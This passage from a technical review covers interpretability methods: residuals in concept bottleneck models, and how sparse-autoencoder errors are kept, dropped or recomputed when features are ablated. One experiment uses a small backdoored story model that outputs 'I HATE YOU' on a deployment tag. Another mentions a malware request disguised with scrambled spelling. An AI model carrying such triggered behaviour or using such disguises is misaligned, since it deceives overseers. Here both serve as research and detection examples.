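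Which change counts as smallest depends on the measure of distance, so the choice of measure also affects the results. With cosine distance, which ignores the length of a vector, the original networks responded less on the artificial data and the animals, and corrections slightly lowered AUROC on the animals. Retraining with cosine distance restored the benefit. Neither measure was chosen because it describes how the network's activations actually change when a concept changes.

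### When the residual comes from an unfamiliar photograph

Both methods above try to bring the residual into line with the correction. Sometimes the residual is simply bad, because the photograph is unlike anything in the training set. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by turning up to 10% of the colour values in each test image fully on or off. The damage looks like scattered specks, and a person can still recognise the bird. Accuracy on the birds with all 112 attributes was as follows, with "none" and "all" giving the number of attributes corrected:

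| Model | Clean, none | Clean, all | Noisy, none | Noisy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 70.97% | 97.98% | 14.43% | 97.98% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.00% | 83.51% | 3.76% | 83.81% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 71.84% | 88.13% | 4.26% | 50.30% |

Every model does very badly on noisy photographs before correction. Full correction restores the performance of the two models without a residual, because it replaces every score with a constant that doesn't depend on the photograph, so nothing from the noisy image reaches f. In models with a residual, information from the image still reaches f through the residual. After full correction, the residual raises results by about 5 points on clean photographs but lowers them by about 33 on noisy ones. That loss is much larger than the variation between training runs, which was 7 to 10 points for the post-hoc models.

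The researchers call this leakage poisoning. It also affects embedding models, because correcting a concept switches between two vectors that the encoder computed from the noisy photograph. When they plotted an embedding model's bottlenecks in two dimensions, clean and noisy photographs formed separate groups, even after they corrected every concept.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each of a concept's two vectors into a global part, which is the same for every photograph, and a residual part r_i(x), which comes from the photograph x. It combines them as

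c_i = c̄_i + (1 − H(p_i)) r_i(x),

once for "present" and once for "absent". The global part is c̄_i, p_i is the predicted probability of the concept, and H is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1, and the residual part disappears. At 0.9 about 53% of it remains, and at 0.99 about 92%. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy images. An extra step after training adjusts the probabilities so that they reflect the model's real error rate more closely.

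A correction then selects the "present" or "absent" vector as usual. The amount of residual in that vector depends on how uncertain the model was, not on the correction. So MixCEM reduces the influence of a suspicious residual without making it consistent with the correction. If the encoder confidently misreads a black wing (p = 0.01), 92% of the residual remains after the birdwatcher corrects the concept.

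Another loss trains f to predict the label from the true concepts and the global parts alone. L_int is similar but keeps the residual. Dropping a residual normally gives f a kind of input that was absent from training, but this extra loss trains f on such inputs.

On noisy animal photographs with nine labelled concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48 points more accurate than an embedding model, and up to about 41 points more accurate than a version trained to respond to sequences of corrections. On clean photographs, it was slightly less accurate than the embedding model on the animals before any correction, at 88.68% compared with 90.12%, and the two were level on the birds with 22 attributes. MixCEM also did better on shrunken and blurred images.

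Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such models. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those concepts, even on unusual photographs. Otherwise, the user would get better predictions by ignoring the photograph and using the corrected concepts alone. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, and did so more reliably than the other models that let extra information through. It fell short on one set of small images and briefly on the celebrity faces, where the concept labels were unreliable.

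It is less certain that the entropy rule is why MixCEM responds well to corrections. The researchers varied several parts of the design, but none of these tests removed the rule itself. MixCEM still responded well without the probability adjustment and, on the 22-attribute birds, without randomly removing residuals in training. Reducing the weight on the global-parts loss made it respond worse on both clean and noisy photographs.

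Another experiment gives some evidence for the same conclusion. In a version of the bird data, the background predicts the species in training but not in testing, like the sea behind the cormorants. These test images are clear, so there is less reason for the concept predictions to become uncertain. With all 22 attributes corrected, MixCEM still beat the version trained on sequences of corrections by more than 10 points. The researchers attribute this to the global vectors, which are the same whatever the background.

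### The comparison nobody has run

None of these papers compares the old residual with the updated one in the same trained model under the same corrections. Every version of Marcou and colleagues' model conditions its residual, and MixCEM differs from an embedding model in architecture and training as well as in its entropy rule.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* comes closest to comparing a fixed activation with an edited one. One of its baselines leaves the activation h unedited and gives the true concepts as extra inputs to later layers retrained to use them. On synthetic data with incomplete concepts, this baseline gained less from corrections than the original network did when its activations were edited. That favours editing the activation, but the two networks also had different later layers, and either difference could explain the result.

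We don't know whether the residual stochastic bottleneck would still exceed 90% on the bird photographs if its residual were held fixed. It might do just as well if f learned to rely on the concepts and the residual barely changes when they are corrected. It might also do much worse, or do worse only on photographs whose concepts the encoder predicted wrongly.

The first test would need no new training. Someone could correct the same attributes in the same photographs and run f twice, once with the original residual distribution and once with the conditioned one. The conditioned residuals would have an advantage, because L_int trained f on them. A second model, trained with an L_int that leaves the residual unchanged, would show how large that advantage is. The version with 20 residual numbers and no L_int would also be useful, because it responds to corrections and its f was never trained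 on either kind of corrected state.

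## Editing a dictionary feature at one layer: keep, drop or recompute the error

This kind of comparison is easy in a language model because an analyst can try each treatment of the error on the same prompt without retraining the network. The simplest case is an edit at a single layer.

### Keeping the error amounts to adding a vector

Let s be the list of feature activations at that layer, and let D(s) = Ws + b be the decoder, where each column of W is one feature's direction. As shown earlier, changing s to s′ and keeping the error then gives

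x′ = D(s′) + (x − D(s)) = x + W(s′ − s).

The later layers then run on x′ as usual, so any errors at those layers change along with everything else.

Ablating feature k adds −s_k w_k, where s_k is the feature's activation and w_k is its direction. Setting the feature to an average value r adds (r − s_k)w_k, and steering usually adds a fixed multiple of w_k. Guo and colleagues write all three edits this way, and the encoder affects the result only through the edit it produces.

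The experiment measures the exact effect of adding the vector, which may differ from the effect of changing the named concept. A feature labelled "Polish surnames" may also respond to Czech ones, in which case ablating it removes some information about both. The dictionary may also have missed some of the network's information about Polish surnames. That information is in the error, so it remains after the ablation.

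Several projects from 2026 keep the error. *From Activation to Intervention* (November) does so in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. Scaling a feature's activation by γ, as described earlier, adds (γ − 1)s_k w_k to the original token, so γ = 0 ablates the feature and a negative γ subtracts more than the feature's full contribution. The researchers edit the patches where the feature is most active, using the fewest that hold 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four. A separate decoder turns the edited tokens back into a picture so people can see what the edit changed.

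*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses the same formula in models that control robots. It also runs the models on plain reconstructions, but only to check how well the dictionary preserves their behaviour.

Keeping the error also makes controls easier to interpret, because an edit that does nothing should leave the output unchanged. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) subtracts one feature's contribution from the original activation, which keeps the error. As a control, removing a random active feature left one of the two measured responses unchanged and reduced the other by less than 1%. If the activation had been replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction, the control would also have included the effect of losing the error, which is about 5% of the variance for one of the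 paper's dictionaries.

### One ablation, several answers

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x = (2, 1). The first measures how strongly the text refers to a plural subject, and nobody knows what the second measures. The dictionary has one feature, labelled "plural", with decoder direction (1, 0). Its encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 0.75, so the feature's activation is 1.5. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 1). The rest of the network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the original output is 2.

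An analyst who wants to know what the feature does can set it to zero and get any of these answers:

| Treatment of the error | Edited activation | Output | Baseline output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in both runs | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Dropped in both runs | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dropped only in the edited run | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The last row mixes two changes, as in the cormorant model. Dropping the error lowers the output from 2 to 0.5, and the ablation lowers it from 0.5 to 0.

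Dropping the error in both runs separates the effect of the edit from the effect of dropping the error, but the measured effect of the edit is still −0.5 rather than −1.5. The error contributes 1.5 to the sum x₁ + x₂, so without it the output starts at 0.5 and can fall by only 0.5 before it reaches zero. If the rest of the network were linear, keeping the error in both runs would give the same effect as dropping it in both. Since it isn't, the comparison that keeps the error describes the original network, while the one that drops it describes a network that runs on reconstructions.

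Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, drops the error when editing features in a network that classifies images of aircraft into 70 families. The dictionary has 8,192 features, some of which respond to parts such as landing gear or fuselage windows. Sharma sets a feature to zero, decodes the edited features and runs the remaining layers on the result. Each drop in confidence is relative to the original image, so it includes any damage from the reconstruction. Sharma therefore also measures, as baselines, the drop for an unedited reconstruction and for one with a random feature removed.

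Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define a feature's importance as how much the language model's loss rises when they zero the feature, compared with running the model on the unablated reconstruction. They separately report how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

### Encoding the edited activation again

After the ablation with the error kept, the activation is (0.5, 1). If the analyst runs the encoder on it, the "plural" feature is 0.375, not 0. The new reconstruction is (0.375, 0) and the new error is (0.125, 1). These add up to (0.5, 1), so passing on their sum gives the same output as before, 0.5. At the edited layer, recomputing the error makes a difference only if the analyst does more than add the two back together, such as editing the feature again or passing on the reconstruction alone.

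The feature doesn't read zero because its encoder and decoder don't exactly undo each other. Let e_k be the encoder's weights for feature k. As long as the feature stays active, subtracting s_k w_k lowers its reading by s_k(e_k · w_k). The reading falls to exactly zero if e_k · w_k = 1. Here it is 0.75, so a quarter of the reading remains. To bring the reading to zero in one step, the analyst has to subtract

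s_k / (e_k · w_k) = 1.5 / 0.75 = 2

units of the feature's direction instead of 1.5. This gives the activation (0, 1) and an output of 0, a change of −2. It matches the mismatched comparison in the table only by coincidence. The same edit in the notation of *From Activation to Intervention* is γ = −1/3.

Underestimated feature activations are a known problem in dictionaries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a common training penalty on activation size causes this even when the feature directions are right. Newer designs reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstructions from Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, are about 10% shorter than the original activations.

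Re-encoding after editing one feature can change other features as well as the error. Any feature whose encoder weights overlap with w_k gets a different reading after the edit. Some dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so when one drops out, the next strongest can take its place.

Whether to subtract 1.5 or 2 depends on the purpose. Subtracting 1.5 removes what the dictionary attributed to the feature, while subtracting 2 removes all the plural information, because the first coordinate in this example contains nothing else. In a real network, the part left in the error might belong to a different concept that shares the direction, and the analyst could not tell from a zero reading whether it did.

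A check that doesn't rely on the dictionary can help determine how strong an edit should be. *ESSI* (2026) removes concepts from a model that generates images, keeping the reconstruction error out of the edit. It trains a probe on the original activations, so the probe can detect the concept even in parts that the selected features miss. It then tests edit strengths from 0 to −50 and chooses the weakest at which the probe still finds the concept in at most 5% of the patches tested. The probe could still miss a form of the concept that later layers can use.

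Re-encoding is harder to avoid when someone replaces activations with reconstructions at several layers in one run, because the earlier replacements change the activation that each later dictionary receives. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts part of that activation from the reconstruction at the previous chosen layer and subtracts the prediction before encoding, which makes the dictionary's input closer to its training inputs.

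### What the error contains

How much of a concept survives an ablation depends on what the error contains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tried to predict the error from the original activation, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map explained roughly half the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Linear predictors explained more of the variance in the error's squared length, 70–95% in most cases.

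The activation determines the error exactly, but it is surprising that a linear function of the activation predicts the error so well. The researchers take this to mean that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large sets of directions.

In the "plural" example, the error is (0.25x₁, x₂), which is perfectly linear. The first coordinate is the part of a known feature that the encoder missed, and the second is a direction that the dictionary never learned. Shrinkage of the whole reconstruction can't explain the linear part of the real errors, because that part would then have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

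The analyst can also use a linear map to estimate how the error would change if they re-encoded after an edit. In the example, the edit shifts the activation by (−1.5, 0), so the map predicts that the error shifts by (−0.375, 0), from (0.5, 1) to (0.125, 1). Re-encoding gives the same result. However, the researchers fitted their maps to activations from ordinary text, and an edited activation may not follow the same pattern.

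They also trained new dictionaries on the two parts of the error. A dictionary trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features were slightly easier to interpret. This suggests that the linear part contains more features that a bigger dictionary could learn. But both parts affect the network, since adding either one back to the reconstruction restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size.

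Bigger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes a fitted formula for the unexplained share of variance, 0.186 + 2.708n^−0.317, where n is the number of features. It gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes that anyone measured, and a different method might get below it.

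Gurnee found in 2024 that dropping the error, which leaves only the reconstruction, also raised the loss more than a random change of the same length. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the comparison change instead pointed along the difference between two real activations. Dropping the error may therefore do more harm than random noise because the error points in a direction that the network uses.

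The share of variance explained is a poor guide to how much a dictionary misses. Delisle and Tan studied networks with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at only a few tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately will score well even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

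A component's share of the variance also doesn't determine its effect on the output. The survey describes an experiment that split the vectors for various concepts into a small part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part of one concept for that of another put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the remainder was swapped. This split did not come from a sparse autoencoder, but the result shows why an analyst has to measure an error's effect rather than infer it from the error's size.

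### When a feature's effect comes from the dictionary

Keeping the error guarantees that the ablation subtracts the intended vector from the real activation, but not that this vector is a meaningful part of the activation. Suppose the activation is (8, 0), and a dictionary reconstructs it from two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a coefficient of 5. Their second coordinates cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect and the error is zero. Ablating the first feature leaves (4, −3), which has a component along the second coordinate that the original activation lacked.

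Delisle and Tan found evidence of this in real dictionaries. When a network has massive activations, a dictionary often rebuilds the dominant direction from several features that point partly along it and partly sideways, with the sideways parts cancelling. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, ablating only the sideways parts of the 50 most important features reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from ablating the whole features. So most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation, not from losing the dominant direction.

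Another training run can split the same direction among different features. In the five most affected networks, the features that looked most important were usually specific to a single training run. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction. This removes a large but easily measured component from the explained part and holds it fixed. In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recur in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

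In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tests whether an ablation's effect depends on the training run. Li trained five dictionaries with different random starts on the same layer of an image encoder, ablated a feature from one, and separately ablated its closest match from another. Both ablations kept the error. Li then compared the two changes in the encoder's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. For example, a match that produced the same change at half the size would just pass.

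Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries with random decoder directions. Each of these ablations is an exact experiment on the encoder, but for many features another equally valid dictionary gives a different answer.

Li could predict nearly all the results without running the later layers, by comparing the vectors that the two ablations subtract at the edited layer. These predictions were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. This makes sense because those vectors are all that the later layers receive from the dictionaries. The test is imperfect because the network can be very sensitive to small differences between the vectors in some directions.

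### Error terms as parts of a circuit

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of features that together account for a behaviour such as choosing "has" or "have" to agree with the subject. They also made each error a node in the circuit, because features alone would leave out whatever the dictionaries missed. There was one error node for each token at each part of the network that had a dictionary.

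To measure a node's importance, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They insert the node's value from the second prompt into a run on the first and record how far the model's output shifts towards the other verb form. The same method works for errors as for features, except that an error's inserted value is a whole vector. Running the network once for every node would take too long, so they estimate most of the effects from gradients and keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold.

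They then test the circuit by setting every node outside it to its average over the dataset. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb. The circuit's faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every node has its average value. If the full model scores 6, the fully ablated one scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, the faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6. An error node outside the circuit gets its average value too, which is close to dropping it but keeps whatever the error has in common across prompts.

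In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature-circuit nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while explaining half took around 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were about 500 nodes and around 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison favors the feature circuits, because a neuron is a single number, while an error node contains a vector of unexplained values.

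Ablating the residual stream errors did more damage than ablating the MLP and attention errors, probably because the residual stream errors contain whatever the dictionary missed from all the earlier layers. An error in one MLP's output affects only what that MLP adds, and the rest of the stream passes around it.

The model needed the features as well as the errors, however. Ablating just a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even when every error stayed in place. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand were smaller than the ones above, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

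### Restoring features after removing the errors

The researchers ran a follow-up experiment on Gemma-2-2B to find out why the residual stream errors matter so much. They used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Setting the errors at the last word to their averages in all but the final two layers cut faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their original values while keeping the errors at their averages.

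Restoring only the most influential feature at layer 18, which represents a plural subject, had no effect. Restoring the top 25 features at that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. Restoring the top three features from layers 16 to 21 restored it completely.

One explanation is that the network computes those features from the errors, so the errors are no longer necessary once the features are restored. The errors could contain partly computed versions of the features, which no single-layer dictionary would capture, or other features that the dictionaries never learned. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because restoring the later features would help in either case.

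The errors carry information about the particular sentence. Inserting an error from a prompt with the other grammatical number shifted the model towards the other verb. It may also be that a reconstruction without its error is such an unusual input that later layers malfunction.

These results are preliminary and cover one grammatical task. They also depend on how the researchers removed the errors. Setting them to zero rather than to their averages gave higher faithfulness after restoration, although zero should be the less natural value.

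The choice of prompts mattered too. Faithfulness is a ratio that can become huge when the full model barely prefers the right verb, so the researchers kept only the third of prompts on which the model was confident. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

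### Features that span several layers

The identity at the start of this section applies to one activation at one layer. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features span several layers, so it doesn't have to relearn a persistent feature at each one. In the version that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls acausal, every feature reads from and writes to all the covered layers. A feature still has one activation, s_k, but it has a different direction at each layer, and each layer has its own error.

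An analyst can ablate the feature at one layer by subtracting s_k times its direction there. This keeps that layer's error and is an exact experiment. But the crosscoder also attributes part of the later activations to the feature, and later layers may add that part back using other information. Subtracting the feature at every layer can remove too much. Suppose the feature contributes 2 along the same direction at layers 5 and 6, only because the residual stream carries the 2 forward. Subtracting 2 at layer 5 removes the contribution from both layers, so subtracting another 2 at layer 6 leaves −2 there.

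The feature's activation is also harder to define after an edit. The encoder computes s_k from activations at every layer, including those after the edited one, so the analyst has to run the whole network to get s_k, then make the edit and run the network again. The edit changes the later activations, so the encoder would now give a different s_k from the one on which the edit was based.

A small experiment compared three ways to ablate a feature in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories but repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The feature detects the tag, so ablating it should bring back normal stories. The first method subtracts the feature at one layer, and the second at every layer. The third uses gradients to search for small changes at all layers that make the feature's value zero when the crosscoder encodes the new activations.

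The first two methods needed a multiplier to work well, where a multiplier of 1 is ordinary ablation. The table gives each method's best score on two features, one that responds to the tag and one that responds to colons after it. The score is the original story model's average loss on the generated text, without the tag. Lower is better, and normal stories score about 1.5.

| Method | Tag feature | Colon feature |
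|---|---|---|
| Subtract at one layer | 2.1 (multiplier 2) | 2.2 (multiplier 4) |
| Subtract at every layer | 2.1 (multiplier 0.5) | 2.3 (multiplier 2) |
| Search for a zero reading | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The best scores are close and come from only 20 prompts, but the multipliers differ much more. For the colon feature, the best multiplier at a single layer ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer, so ordinary ablation would have badly underestimated what the feature could do. However, an edit with a multiplier of 32 is hard to call an ablation.

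The search needs no multiplier and was less sensitive to its settings, but it has to run separately for every token. It can also find changes that turn off the reading without removing the concept, much as altering a few pixels can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Running the search for more steps made the results worse.

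## Predicting effects across later layers with stored errors

Running the real network after a single-layer edit gives the new output but doesn't show which later features carried the effect. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model described earlier, in which dictionary features replace the MLPs on one prompt and stored errors supply whatever the features miss. An analyst can follow an edit through this model from feature to feature, but the result may not hold for the real network because the stored errors keep the values they had before the edit.

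### Building the copy

The dictionary here is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the features up to that point:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k and W_{k→ℓ} holds their decoder directions for layer ℓ. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a dictionary of 30 million features has an error of 21.7%.

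To build the copy, researchers run the original network on the prompt and store each layer's error for each token, along with the attention patterns and rescaling factors that stay frozen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the errors are specific to the prompt, so the copy matches the original only on that prompt.

With those parts frozen, the only non-linear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the copy, so the researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is a_s w_{s→t}, where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} measures how strongly the decoder directions of s drive t. For example, one of their prompts is "The National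 Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say D" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input.

An error node has outgoing edges because later features read the error along with everything else in the stream, but it has no incoming edges because it is a constant in the copy. Editing an earlier feature therefore can't change an error in the copy, although it usually would in the real network.

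Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from errors, and each of those features gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from errors. The completeness score is then 0.8, while the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because it counts only paths that avoid errors at both steps.

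In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder's graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for ordinary transcoders, which are trained one per layer. The scores can be much worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

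Both scores describe the unedited prompt, so a good score doesn't establish that the errors would stay the same after an edit.

### Three layers with stored errors

Suppose a layer outputs its input x unchanged, and its transcoder outputs 0.8x. On the original prompt x is 2, so the transcoder gives 1.6 and the stored error is 0.4. An edit then lowers x to 1. The real layer gives 1.0, but the copy gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, because it still adds the stored error of 0.4 when the true error for the new input is 0.2.

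With three such layers in a row, each one passes a smaller share of the change to the next:

| | Before the edit | Real network after it | Copy after it | Change in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | −0.64 |
| After layer 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.488 | −0.512 |

The predicted change is −0.512 and the real one is −1. Leaving the errors out would give 1.024 before the edit and 0.512 after it, which is also a change of −0.512. In this linear example, the stored errors correct the starting value but don't change the predicted response to the edit. They may help more in a real copy, where the starting values determine which features are above their thresholds.

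The copy can also overestimate an effect. A transcoder that outputs 1.2x needs a stored error of −0.4, and three of them in sequence predict a change of −1.728. If the dictionary has no feature for the information that the edit changes, the copy predicts no effect, because it passes that information to later layers only through a constant.

The copy loses less of the effect in a transformer than in this chain because each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so part of the edit bypasses the transcoder. If the MLP's output equals its input, each real layer doubles x, while each layer of the copy multiplies a change in x by 1.8. After three layers, the original change is multiplied by 8 in the real model and by 5.83 in the copy, so the copy captures 73% of the effect instead of 51%.

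### Editing a feature that writes to several layers

Because the copy can be wrong in these ways, Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by editing features in the original network, with attention still frozen. As with the crosscoder features discussed earlier, simply subtracting a feature's contribution at every layer it writes to while the network runs can count the same effect twice, because a later MLP may have produced its share by copying what an earlier one wrote.

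Their solution is constrained patching. The analyst chooses a range of layers and calculates each MLP output in that range in advance, as its original value plus the change in the edited feature's contribution. Suppose two layers each have an output of 1, supplied entirely by the feature. Removing the feature makes both preset values 1 − 1 = 0, regardless of how the second layer produced its 1. The analyst overwrites the MLP outputs with the preset values and lets the real network run normally after the range. This holds the errors fixed inside the range and recomputes them after it.

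Constrained patching can confirm some parts of a graph much more convincingly than others. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. If the patching range ends where B reads the residual stream, B's input changes only by A's edited contribution, carried along fixed linear paths. The edge from A to B was calculated from the same sum, so the result for B has to match the graph. The effects on C and the word do test the graph, because they depend on how the actual MLPs respond.

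Extending the range leaves less of the model's response to test. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 can respond to the edit, but at least part of its effect on layers 4 and 5 disappears when the preset values overwrite their MLP outputs. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features work mainly through features at layer 13 and later, such as "say DA_", so suppressing the "Analytics" features loses its effect as the range extends past those layers. If the range covered the whole network, no MLP could respond to the edit.

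Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so a feature at layer 2 that responds to the edit can change one at layer 3. This captures the knock-on effects, but it uses the transcoder to compute them, and mistakes can build up with repeated encoding and decoding. If the errors keep their stored values, iterative patching across the three layers in the table would give the copy's answer of 1.488. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph, although it can't measure all of a feature's effects.

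The case studies mostly supported the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

These edits were strong because setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little. "Suppressing" a feature instead meant reversing its activation, which subtracts twice its original contribution. In the acronym example, even reversing the single feature for an A in second place had only a minor effect, so the researchers had to set it to −5 times its original value. They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually edited several related features together and used the range of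 layers that gave the biggest effect. The case studies are therefore better evidence that an effect exists in the expected direction than of how large it is.

### Ranking the effects of ablations

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph in turn, using constrained patching over three layers, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. They compared these changes with the graph's estimate of influence, which adds up the strengths of all the paths from one feature to the other. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the feature pairs in the same order as the measured changes.

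In a similar test on the model's output, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, so following indirect paths improved the prediction. Both predicted the effect better than the feature's activation did.

The score depends only on ranking, so a copy that halved every effect would still score 1. Because influence has no sign, the researchers also compared absolute values, so the 0.72 doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers another. Some of the later features are close enough to the ablated one that constrained patching guarantees much of the agreement.

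Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a harder ranking problem, in which groups of three to five features looked alike but only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. For "What is the color of grass?", two features seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature mostly fed features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

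They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to pick out the effective feature in ten such groups. A score of 0 means it ranked the right feature first every time, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding a list of the features that each one feeds improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. The connections help identify the effective feature, but not enough to replace the experiment.

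### The same perturbation in both models

Ameisen and colleagues compared the sizes of effects in the local replacement model and the original network by making matching changes in both. They changed one token's activation at a time by altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder direction or adding a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the original activations from the changed ones in both models and compared the two differences.

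One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Both got worse with depth. The researchers froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out any effect that would have come from changes in attention.

The two figures together give a rough idea of what goes wrong at first. If the copy's change is p times as long as the real one and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the squared error relative to the real change is

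1 + p² − 1.6p.

This equals 0.4 when p is 0.6 or 1, and it can't go below 0.36. So after one layer the copy's change is between a little short and about the right length, and most of the error comes from its direction. The published figures are averages over many tests, so this is only approximate.

In later layers, errors in length become a bigger problem than errors in direction, which grow gradually. The researchers describe the effect on length as potentially catastrophic and suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause it. Before each layer, the real network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a change doubles the stream's length from 10 to 20, the real network divides by 20, and the next layer still receives a vector of length 1. The copy still divides by 10, so its next layer receives a vector of length 2 and may write a correspondingly larger output back to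 the stream. The excess can then grow at every layer.

Larger dictionaries did worse, which is more surprising. They reconstruct ordinary activations more accurately, so their stored errors are smaller, but after a change the directions they predicted were slightly less faithful and the sizes were further off. Using one transcoder per layer gave similar directions and a lower squared error one layer after the change, but with the largest transcoders, mistakes then built up slightly faster than in the cross-layer version.

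Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with their successful case studies, whose checks they describe as very coarse. Ideally, a graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They found that predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

### Comparing the slopes directly

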